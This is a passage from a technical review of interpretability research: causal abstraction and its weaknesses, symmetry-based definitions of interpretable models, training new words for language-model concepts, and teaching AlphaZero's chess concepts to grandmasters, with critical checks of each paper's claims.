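These definitions do not limit how complicated the translation map can be, so, as Marconato and colleagues note, an account can fit even if nobody can follow the map. Their stricter version, aligned causal abstraction, also requires the map to satisfy block alignment. Its map goes from the person's concepts to the machine's variables, which makes the machine's account the abstraction, whereas usually the human account is.

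Their example uses the heated metal again. In the person's account, temperature causes colour. Suppose the metal does not glow at 20°C, and at 800°C it has a glow of 0.6 on her scale from 0 to 1. The machine has one variable for the temperature in Fahrenheit and another for the glow on a scale from 0 to 10. Each is aligned with one of her concepts, but no equation in the machine connects the two. Now take cold metal and set its temperature to 800°C:

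| Route | Machine's temperature | Machine's glow |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the effects in the person's account, then translate | 1,472 | 6 |
| Translate the intervention, then work out the effects in the machine | 1,472 | 0 |

The two routes disagree, so the abstraction fails even though both variables are aligned.

Photographs of real heated metal would not reveal the missing link between temperature and glow, but the link matters when someone changes the machine's temperature variable to test a hypothetical. The machine's variables then represent metal that is at 800°C and does not glow. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has the same limitation, since correcting one concept does not change the others. It can satisfy the definition only for concepts that do not cause one another.

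### A translation map that fits anything

A useful definition should reject wrong accounts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction rejects hardly any if the new coordinates can be any invertible function of a layer's activity. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can, even if there are infinitely many.
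- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to carry out the account's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, any account that computes the right answers fits the network perfectly under every interchange intervention. The assumptions are fairly mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that the second one almost certainly holds for transformers, the networks behind most language models, when their weights are random and we ignore rounding.

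The proof works because a map can act as a lookup table if every input has its own state. We give the state for 27 + 64 two coordinates, "carry 1" and a tag that identifies the sum. The state for 18 + 11 gets "carry 0" and a different tag. Replacing the carry for 27 + 64 with the one for 18 + 11 produces "carry 0" with the tag for 27 + 64, which no input produces by itself. We can therefore choose which state this combination maps back to, and we pick one from which the network outputs 81. This works even if the network has memorised every sum and never computes a carry.

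Even an account with a pointless step would fit. Suppose an account records 1 if the first number is odd and 0 if it is even, adds this record to the sum, then checks the first number again and subtracts 1 if it is odd. This always gives the right sum, but replacing the record for 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 changes it from 1 to 0, so the account gives 90 instead of 91. A suitable lookup table makes the network output 90 too.

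The theorem shows that such maps exist but not that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used small reversible neural networks as maps and tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. According to the account, the model first identifies the giver and then names the other person.

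With the most complex maps, the account fitted models with random weights perfectly, although these models cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover such models, because it assumes the network answers correctly. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map for it reached near-perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

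The result for random models depends on the test sentences using names that appeared in training, though the sentences themselves did not. When the researchers tested on new names, they could not find a map that worked for the random model, but they still found a perfect one for the trained model. The random model's map had probably memorised the names, so this experiment is weaker evidence against causal abstraction than the 100% accuracy suggests. Some maps were also too hard to learn. In a task about whether two pairs of vectors match, accuracy stayed at about 50% for an account that just stores the first vector.

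Another experiment is more worrying because the researchers knew which account was right. They used a task with the same logical form as the loan formula, and trained one network to use the equivalent of the "security" step and another to use the two separate conditions. With linear maps, the right account fitted the second layer of each network perfectly, while the wrong one scored about 0.65 in the first network and 0.75 in the second. With non-linear maps, the two accounts scored almost the same, even on new inputs.

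### Thousands of accounts of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that a similar problem arises without elaborate translation maps. They trained networks small enough for a computer to go through possible explanations one by one. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. A person could describe XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and these accounts have different intermediate steps.

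The researchers took two candidate accounts and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match the accounts to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including at least one for each account. They then searched the network for parts that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 such parts, which had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

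The larger number exaggerates the disagreement, because two parts count as different even if they differ by a single connection. Also, a part that works alone may not be the one the full network relies on. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms passed the causal test perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when the search started from accounts, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started from the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Nobody can count the explanations of a language model in this way, but in a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working parts in the last few layers alone.

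### Restricting the translation map

One reply is to forbid lookup tables. Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations. Other restrictions include D2, which requires a machine variable to rise or fall steadily with its concept, and the requirement that a person be able to follow the map. The latter would rule out a lookup table between a person's concepts and the network's own neurons. But for post-hoc explanations, Marconato and colleagues require only the extracted concepts to be aligned, and a lookup table can extract a perfectly aligned "carry" from a network that never uses a carry.

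Any restriction on the map relies on an assumption about how networks store information, which may be wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A tester who allows only simple maps may therefore miss variables that the network uses, but allowing any map may lead the tester to find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general solution. They suggest linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the variables linearly, and otherwise some compromise between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

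Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but affects nothing. The neuron's activity, a, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Another activity, b, determines the verb. The model writes "is" when b is negative and "are" when b is positive. Both subjects are singular, so b is −1 for both.

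We can now use a linear map to describe each state by the coordinates a and b − a. "The man" has the coordinates (−1, 0) and "the woman" has (1, −2). If we copy the woman's first coordinate into the man's state, we get (1, 0). Converting back gives b = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model writes "are". The test suggests that gender controls whether the verb is plural, but only the map links the two.

They prove that a linear map can create such a link when one direction in the network's activity cleanly separates the inputs, another direction controls the output, and the inputs form tight enough groups. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found these "parasite features" in real models, including one for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry in this model, but a rotation followed by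 a linear map on just two dimensions found a variable that seemed to control the tens digit.

Deleting those two dimensions barely affected the model's accuracy, which fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so the dimensions may play a small part. But the researchers could also use the same carry signal to change sums by amounts other than 10, which a real carry never does.

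Two other papers restrict the map further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot enlarge a signal. This makes it harder to turn a faint difference between inputs into a large change of output, but these maps include rotations, which can still produce parasite features. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) keeps some of the network's own activations as the variables instead of learning a map. It replaces the other activations with simpler mechanisms and tests the smaller network with interchange interventions. This rules out lookup tables, but the remaining variables may not correspond to any human concept.

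### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

Another reply is to require that an account also hold for inputs unlike those used to find it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that this requirement becomes more important as search methods become more powerful, because they can then overfit more easily. For example, if a model decides whether a price lies between two limits, a tester could look for the relevant variable using prices in Canadian dollars and then test it on prices in Turkish lira.

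Such tests protect well against memorised lookup tables, as the experiment with new names showed. But a failure is hard to interpret, because the network may handle lira differently while the account is still right about dollars. Success is not conclusive either. The parasite features also worked on inputs that the researchers had kept out of training, and so did the non-linear maps that fitted the wrong account of the loan-like task.

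*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) makes better use of partial failures by sorting inputs into groups in which values can be swapped successfully between members. It then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Overall accuracy can hide such groups. If an account is exactly right for 80% of inputs and useless for the rest, only 64% of random pairs consist of two inputs from the first group, so the accuracy could be as low as 64%. A tester might then reject an account that describes most inputs perfectly. The groups show where the account holds, but the account then covers fewer inputs.

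### Accepting several accounts

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If several accounts predict the network's behaviour and help people control it, a user could choose whichever is most convenient, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which describe the same motions in different terms. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an entirely different account should be rejected merely because it has one more node.

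This tolerance is harmless for a loan applicant, since both accounts of the loan model predict every decision. But an auditor could not tell whether the model uses ethnicity if one account included it as an intermediate step, another did not, and both passed the test.

Where uniqueness matters, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, which require an account to cover all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. The deletion test on Llama is a useful related check. If the model used the supposed carry, deleting it should have caused errors in many of the sums that need one. The test is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted component.

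## Attempts at a single definition of interpretability

Causal abstraction tests whether an explanation fits a network, but it does not define what makes a network interpretable to somebody. Pietro Barbiero and a changing group of co-authors have tried to define this in three papers, each revising the one before.

### The same answer by two routes

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) starts from an informal idea in earlier work, that a model is interpretable if a user can correctly predict its results. The paper compares two routes from an input x to an answer in the user's words. On one route, the model m computes an output and a map τ translates it. On the other, τ translates the input and the user works out the answer with a mental model h. The model is interpretable to that user if the routes agree for every input:

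h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x))

The paper calls this condition *inference equivariance*. In its example, a model receives two numbers that describe a digit, and τ translates them as "one" and "red". For the input (0,0), the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". The user hears that the digit is neither a one nor red, concludes that it is a zero, and also answers "even".

The condition compares only final answers, without the interventions used in causal abstraction. The two loan networks described earlier, one with a "security" step and one without, would therefore be equally interpretable to anyone who knows the loan formula. Meeting the condition is enough for predicting a network's decisions, but not for understanding how the network makes them.

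The paper concludes that any function is interpretable in principle, because some τ and h always make the routes agree. This allows absurd cases, as unrestricted translation maps do in causal abstraction. For example, if τ translates both "approved" and "refused" as "the bank has decided", the routes agree for every applicant, but the user learns nothing.

Interpretability also comes in degrees. Someone who believes that the bank approves everyone with a high income agrees with the loan model on seven of the eight inputs, so the model is partly interpretable to her. Post-hoc explanation requires a second agreement, since a simpler stand-in model has to match the original and the user's beliefs have to match the stand-in.

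Checking the condition input by input quickly becomes impossible. A picture of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to check. The paper wrongly says that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰. A picture would need about 17 × 17 pixels to exceed that number.

### Three more symmetries

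The second paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, January 2026, revised in June), keeps inference equivariance and adds three conditions. A symmetry is a property that stays the same under some change, as a circle looks the same after a rotation. By "actionable" the paper means that a researcher can derive rules for building models from the definition. It proposes that four symmetries are enough:

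| Symmetry | Condition | Problem it solves |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every x | earlier definitions were informal |
| Information invariance | a summary Z has far less entropy than the input X, but I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X) | there are too many inputs to check |
| Concept-closure invariance | a sentence and its translation are true of the same objects | some translations change the meaning |
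| Structural invariance | every model in the class corresponds to one of the user's mental models, with the same structure | matching answers do not show how the model behaves |

Information invariance requires the model to discard details that do not affect its output Y. If a bank's model reads a long application letter but uses only three yes-or-no facts from it, a user needs to check only eight cases (2ᴷ for K such facts) instead of every possible letter.

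*Foundations of Interpretable Models* had already proved a theorem to this effect, and also claimed that fast checking is impossible without such a summary. That claim is true only if we know nothing about the functions involved. For example, if the model and the user's mental model are both linear in D features and agree on D + 1 suitable inputs, they agree on every input, so no summary is needed. The eight checks also cover only the step from facts to decision, so they don't test whether the model extracts the facts correctly from the letters.

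Concept-closure invariance treats a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The objects must be exactly those of which all the sentences are true, and the sentences must be exactly those that are true of all the objects. A translation may therefore turn "black" into the French "noir", which covers the same objects, but not into "un". The condition rules out translating "approved" as "the bank has decided", because the bank has also decided about the refused applicants. It also rules out the "no debt" entry that covers debts to only one bank.

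Structural invariance concerns the kinds of function a user can reason about. In the paper's example, a student can reason only with linear formulas and a researcher can also use quadratic ones, so a quadratic model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. One such model is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true and 0 otherwise. The student would try to write it as w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b. The output for (0,0) must be 0, so b is 0. The outputs for (1,0) and (0,1) must be 1, so both weights are 1. The formula then gives 2 for (1,1), where XOR is 0, so no linear formula works. The researcher can write XOR as (c₁ − c₂)², which is correct for all four inputs.

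### What follows from the symmetries

The paper presents many familiar requirements as consequences of these conditions, and uses the conditions to disqualify some popular methods:

| Symmetry | Properties it is supposed to yield | Methods it disqualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Information invariance | sparsity, compactness, completeness, modularity | LIME, SHAP and other importance scores on raw inputs |
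| Concept-closure invariance | alignment with the user's vocabulary, faithfulness, fidelity | decision trees and additive models applied to pixels |
| Structural invariance | dependence on the user and task; linearity and monotonicity as special cases | sparse autoencoders, and concept models with an unrestricted network as the head |

It also shows that learning a concept from labels, correcting a concept and asking a counterfactual question can all be written as updating probabilities on new evidence. It derives actionability and interactivity from this result.

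Most of these derivations are short remarks without proofs, and some do not hold. Completeness follows, because a summary that keeps all the information about the output is enough to compute it. Sparsity does not follow, because a summary made of a hundred copies of one yes-or-no fact has only one bit of entropy but a hundred features. Faithfulness does not follow from concept-closure invariance, because a reason can be stated in words that mean exactly what the listener takes them to mean and still be false of the model, as in the example of the red sports car. A concept bottleneck is faithful because its output depends only on the concepts, a property that falls under information invariance.

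Whether an explanation is disqualified depends more on the model's inputs than on the explanation method. SHAP scores for the loan model are in the user's vocabulary because its inputs are facts the applicant understands, while SHAP scores for pixels are not.

A greater difficulty is that a model can satisfy all four conditions and explain nothing. Suppose a bank's model has a single concept, "meets our criteria", which is true of exactly the applicants it approves. This concept contains all the information about the output. Applicants understand the phrase and would apply it to the same people. The step from concept to decision is as simple as possible, and anyone told that an applicant meets the criteria will correctly predict approval. The bank could then tell an applicant, "We approved you because you meet our criteria." To reject this explanation, we have to say what she wanted to know,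 which none of the four symmetries takes into account.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

In June 2026, Barbiero and colleagues presented the Standard Interpretable Model (SIM), a procedure for turning requirements into models. It starts with a description of the user and expresses that user's needs as premises. It then turns each premise into a symmetry, and each symmetry into a constraint that a developer can measure or build in.

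The first version expressed the theory in Lagrangian mechanics, a formulation of classical physics, and treated training as the motion of a particle through a landscape whose low points are accurate and interpretable models. A later revision moves the mechanics to an appendix. This doesn't weaken the theory, because the equations amount to gradient descent with momentum but no friction, so the particle swings past the low points instead of settling in one.

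In the worked-out version, the user is a "bounded and formal" entity with a fixed vocabulary, a meaning for each word, and limited time or computing power. There are three premises.

Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. Training enforces this constraint through the comparison of directions of change described earlier, penalising every case in which the model's score does not rise when the user's does.

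The output must depend only on shared concepts, so a change that affects no shared concept must not affect the output. The violation of this constraint is the fraction of the output gradient's squared length that lies in directions that change no shared concept, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the output is 3 × income + 4 × postcode score, and income is the only shared concept. The gradient is (3, 4), which has squared length 3² + 4² = 25. The postcode score contributes 16 of this, so the violation is 16/25 = 0.64.

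Finally, the output must depend on the concepts in a way the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues describe each class of functions by a change that leaves its members the same. For example, a linear function stays the same when each of its values is replaced by the average of the values at equal distances on either side. For f(c) = 2c + 1, the values at 2 and 4 are 5 and 9, and their average is 7, which is f(3). For f(c) = c², the values at 2 and 4 are 4 and 16, and their average is 10, but f(3) is 9, so a user who can reason only about linear functions could not reason about this one.

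A developer can add the three constraints to the training loss as penalties or build them into the architecture. Penalties work with any model, but they don't guarantee that the constraints hold away from the training data. In one small experiment, Barbiero and colleagues penalised violations of the second premise at a single point. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the output followed the concept near that point but not elsewhere, while a bottleneck satisfied the premise everywhere.

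The architectural guarantee for the first premise is much weaker than the paper suggests. The design is meant to find a direction in the model's internal space along which the higher-rated example scores higher in every pair that a person has rated differently. The proof covers only the training pairs, and it assumes that the differences between the paired examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Three examples with three different ratings break this assumption, because the difference between the lowest-rated and highest-rated examples is the sum of the other two differences. Comparing only examples with neighbouring ratings would avoid the problem.

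### A leak that passes every test

For yes-or-no concepts, the first symmetry only ensures that objects with the concept score higher than objects without it. The scores can still carry other information, as the earlier example of redness and shape showed.

The leaky bank model described earlier has exactly this fault. Its "no debt" score is 1 for applicants without debts, 0.4 for debtors with a guarantor and 0.1 for debtors without one. Everyone without debts scores above everyone with debts, so the first symmetry holds. The output depends only on the two concept scores, so the second holds. The third holds even for a user who can follow only linear formulas, because the model can approve an applicant whenever

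income + "no debt" score > 1.25

A high-income debtor with a guarantor scores 1.4 and gets the loan, while one without a guarantor scores 1.1 and does not. No low-income applicant can score more than 1. The model therefore passes all three tests even though its "no debt" score contains hidden information about guarantors.

There are two ways to close this gap. One is to restrict the model's concepts to two values. The first symmetry then requires them to match the user's exactly, so they cannot vary while the user's concepts stay the same. The other is to define the second symmetry in terms of the user's concepts instead of the model's. The leaky model would then fail, because gaining a guarantor changes the decision without changing income or debt as the applicant understands them. In their experiments, Barbiero and colleagues limit leakage by training the head on true concept labels, which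 is sensible but not required by the definition.

### Auditing existing models

The constraints can also serve as measurements. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and tested whether three vision-language models ranked them correctly by redness. The models' rankings often differed from the true order and from one another, and two models gave different answers when the images appeared in a different order. One of these two, Moondream2, ranked the images perfectly when the researchers matched each image to the nearest of a set of examples already sorted by redness, so its image encoder did contain the information needed to rank them, at least for red digits.

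For chains of thought from the language model Qwen2.5, violations of the second premise scored above 0.8, and Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning was largely independent of the prediction. This fits earlier evidence from hint tests, but the score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A few random directions hardly overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions, so unrelated text could score close to 1. A score of 0.8 might then mean more overlap than chance.

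They also examined Steerling-8B, which they describe as the largest concept-based model available. It has about 33,000 concepts learned with labels and about 101,000 learned without. Its predictions seemed to depend almost entirely on about 500 of the labelled concepts. But the calculation left out the unlabelled concepts, so the result does not show that 500 named concepts explain what the full model writes. Restricting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse.

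### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

A model that satisfies the second premise can use only the information in its concepts, so it loses accuracy if they omit something relevant. Barbiero and colleagues try to recover that accuracy by adding a *residual*, a second component that receives the whole input and corrects the interpretable part's prediction.

The residual must meet two conditions. *Isolation* means that the interpretable part learns exactly what it would have learned alone, so switching off the residual leaves the same model as training without it. *Consistency* means that changing a concept has the same effect with the residual as without it. If setting "round" to 0 lowers the interpretable part's score for "apple" by 0.5, it must also lower the full model's score for "apple" by 0.5.

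To test the idea, they trained five small language models on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The vocabulary had 2,000 tokens, and the interpretable models used 623 automatically extracted concepts. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Residual | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
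| Ordinary language model | 4.2 million | – | the baseline | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 4.9 million | none | over 10 times the baseline | the standard for comparison |
| Bottleneck with free residual | 9.8 million | unrestricted | within a small factor of the baseline | about a third of the standard |
| Steerling-like model | 6.1 million | trained to avoid concept information | within a small factor of the baseline | the weakest |
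| New design (ICRM) | 6.0 million | isolated, and trained for consistency | the best of the four interpretable models | about twice that of the free residual |

All four interpretable models predicted the concept labels accurately. In both the new design and the plain bottleneck, turning on a group of concepts more than doubled the probability of the related words. An unrestricted residual absorbs most of a concept's effect, but isolation with consistency preserves much of it.

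The experiments tested whether interpretable models could match the accuracy of opaque ones, and adding a residual closed most of the gap. However, the new design has about 43% more parameters than the ordinary model, and all five models are more than 800 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter model such as Steerling-8B.

More importantly, the accurate version of the model does not satisfy the definition. The residual responds to parts of the input that no concept covers, so the output can change while every concept stays the same, which violates the second symmetry. Isolation protects the interpretable part from the residual, but it does not protect the final output. Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless count the new design as satisfying this symmetry. It does so only with the residual switched off, and its perplexity then returns to roughly that of the plain bottleneck. Users must therefore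 still choose between an accurate model and a fully explained one, although they can make that choice by switching the residual on or off.

### Can there be a universal definition?

In a 2023 machine learning textbook, Kevin Murphy concluded that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, because it depends on the user and the task. *Actionable Interpretability* replies that the lack of a definition has held the field back, and that its symmetries account for differences between users because their formulas include the user.

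The reply is partly right. "Interpretable to h" can have one definition for everybody, just as "taller than h" does. But most of the content lies in the description of h, and different descriptions lead to different conclusions about whether the same model is interpretable. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* had already conceded that its definition is "not universal". The SIM is even less universal, since it is a template in which different premises produce different theories. Barbiero and colleagues compare these to the different geometries that follow from different postulates. Murphy could accept both the single definition and these limits on it.

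The symmetries may also leave out some properties of interpretability. *Actionable Interpretability* allows researchers to add symmetries as they discover more properties. This makes the framework flexible but weakens the hypothesis that four symmetries are enough, because no missing property could then count against it. For instance, the January version mentions stability as a common requirement but does not derive it. Barbiero and colleagues list the completeness of their premises as an open question, which is more defensible.

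A third objection is that few researchers in the field know the mathematics. The second paper relies on category theory, which describes structures through the maps between them, but argues that simple examples can convey each symmetry. They do, and the SIM's constraints require little more than calculus, so this objection is now much weaker.

Other researchers would define success by usefulness. As Barbiero and colleagues report, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) want to choose methods by whether they solve problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2026) want to judge research by whether people can act on its results. Haufe and colleagues likewise argued that an explanation can be correct about the model and still be inadequate for what people use it for. Barbiero and colleagues reply that Nanda's and Orgad's groups do not say how to design a model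 that meets their standards, and that the SIM does.

This fairly describes what the SIM adds, but it does not answer the objection. A model can satisfy every constraint and still fail to help anyone, as the "meets our criteria" example shows. For Merry and colleagues, an explanation depends on its audience, language and purpose. The SIM describes the first two in detail but leaves the purpose to whoever chooses the premises. An applicant who wants to know what to change and an auditor looking for discrimination could share a vocabulary and a way of reasoning, and still need different concepts in the bottleneck.

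Real users are also not formal reasoners. The student who cannot write XOR as a linear formula will immediately understand "one or the other, but not both". Even a person who understands linear formulas cannot follow every linear model. A linear map from 623 concepts to 2,000 tokens has about 1.2 million weights, yet it satisfies the third symmetry for a "bounded" user who reasons linearly, because the condition restricts the kind of function but not its size. A developer could add a size limit as a further premise, but the theory does not specify what that limit should be.

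None of the replies in *Actionable Interpretability* addresses this objection. The SIM comes closer. Barbiero and colleagues say that once the premises are fixed, whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical question that needs no user study, but that choosing the premises and presenting the model do call for studies with people. This division is sound, so the strength of a proof of interpretability depends on the evidence for its premises. In the experiment with New York flat prices, the two-feature and eight-feature models were both linear and used familiar features, so both would satisfy the three symmetries for a user who reasons linearly. Yet people who could see the coefficients were the best at predicting the two-feature model's outputs and the worst at predicting those of the eight-feature model.

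## Machine concepts that have no human word

The tests of alignment described so far search the machine for matches to a person's vocabulary, so they miss any machine concept the person has no word for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, any coherent piece of information that a network reuses counts as a concept, whether or not people can describe it. According to the survey, researchers have seldom looked for the concepts people can't describe.

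*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a mild example of such a concept. Some sparse-autoencoder features seem to mean "begins with" a particular letter, such as b. But depending on the letter, such a feature also covers 25–90% of the tokens (words or parts of words) that have the letter in second place but not first, compared with only 3–27% of those that have it in neither place. A better name would be "has the letter near the start", which English can express in a short phrase but not in a single word.

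### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the mismatch is usually much larger. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. Even concepts that seem shared, such as "sentiment", probably differ on close inspection. They see interpretability as a communication problem and propose to solve it by inventing new words (neologisms).

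A useful new word is neither too detailed nor too general. Suppose a bank's model has a concept for applicants who spend less whenever they earn less. A word for one applicant's exact payments would apply to nobody else, while "finances" would apply to everyone. A word for the habit could be used in thousands of explanations. It could also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

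New words may also reduce confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", and readers could easily assume from that name that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment. They would be more likely to check if the name were unfamiliar.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but at a length that makes communication cumbersome. This is a good argument that new words would be convenient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary". A person can have a concept without a word for it, or can build it from concepts they already have. Showing that our vocabulary is insufficient would require a machine concept that no description in ordinary words can convey.

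### Training a new word

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a new token, use it in prompts, and pair each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the new token's embedding to make the preferred answers more likely. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, it behaves exactly as before when the prompt does not contain the new token.

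They tested this on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions when the request used "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

The second experiment tested variety by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within 10 guesses 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69) and within 40 guesses over 99% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. A new word, trained as a request for a different answer, made the guesses much more varied and greatly increased the chance of success.

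People already have words for length and variety, so these experiments do not show a gap in human vocabulary. A third experiment tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma rated its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, the average rating was 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The word therefore worked in phrases it had not appeared in during training, but the difference was small, and nobody tested whether people had learned what makes Gemma rate an answer highly.

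*Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new embeddings using only definitions of the concept, again with the model fixed. This avoids the need to collect examples, but works only for concepts that someone can already define.

### Asking a model what a word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts on a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, and then asked the model what the words meant. It could often describe them, although its training had included no descriptions. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. The percentages show how far each version moved the model from its usual answers (0%) to the training examples (100%):

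| Concept | New word | Full description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The full descriptions worked well on average, but a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. The descriptions may therefore include habits that were evident in Gemma's answers but that Gemma had not described.

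One of Gemma's synonyms for the "one-sentence" word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini's fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for brevity and people do not. The models' use of this ordinary English word is not aligned with its human meaning, and someone who read the word in an explanation would have no reason to suspect that.

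Some of the other synonyms are less informative, because training had to start from the embedding of an existing word, and the synonyms may mostly reflect that word. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

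The researchers also trained a new word for a property that has no everyday name, namely that Gemini assigns an answer a higher probability than it assigns a reference answer. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had this property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word communicated the property better than the examples did, but only to the model, not to a person.

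### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

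They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal space. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so they compared the continuation it chose with a clearly worse one. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity at the same step of each, they looked for a v with small weights such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

For example, if the activity is (2, 5) in the chosen continuation and (2, 1) in the worse one, then v = (0, 1) separates them, because its dot product is 5 with the first and 1 with the second. The chosen plan increases whatever v measures. The paper also reverses the inequality to find what a plan avoids, and neither search needs human labels.

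Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the earlier version learned more from this training than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

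The second filter tested for novelty. It kept a direction only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The test compares AlphaZero's games only with games people have played, which may not reflect everything people know.

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

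| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. Each idea is familiar to strong players, but the combination surprised them. Schut and colleagues admit it is unclear what this puzzle has in common with another puzzle for the same concept.

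Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. If each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

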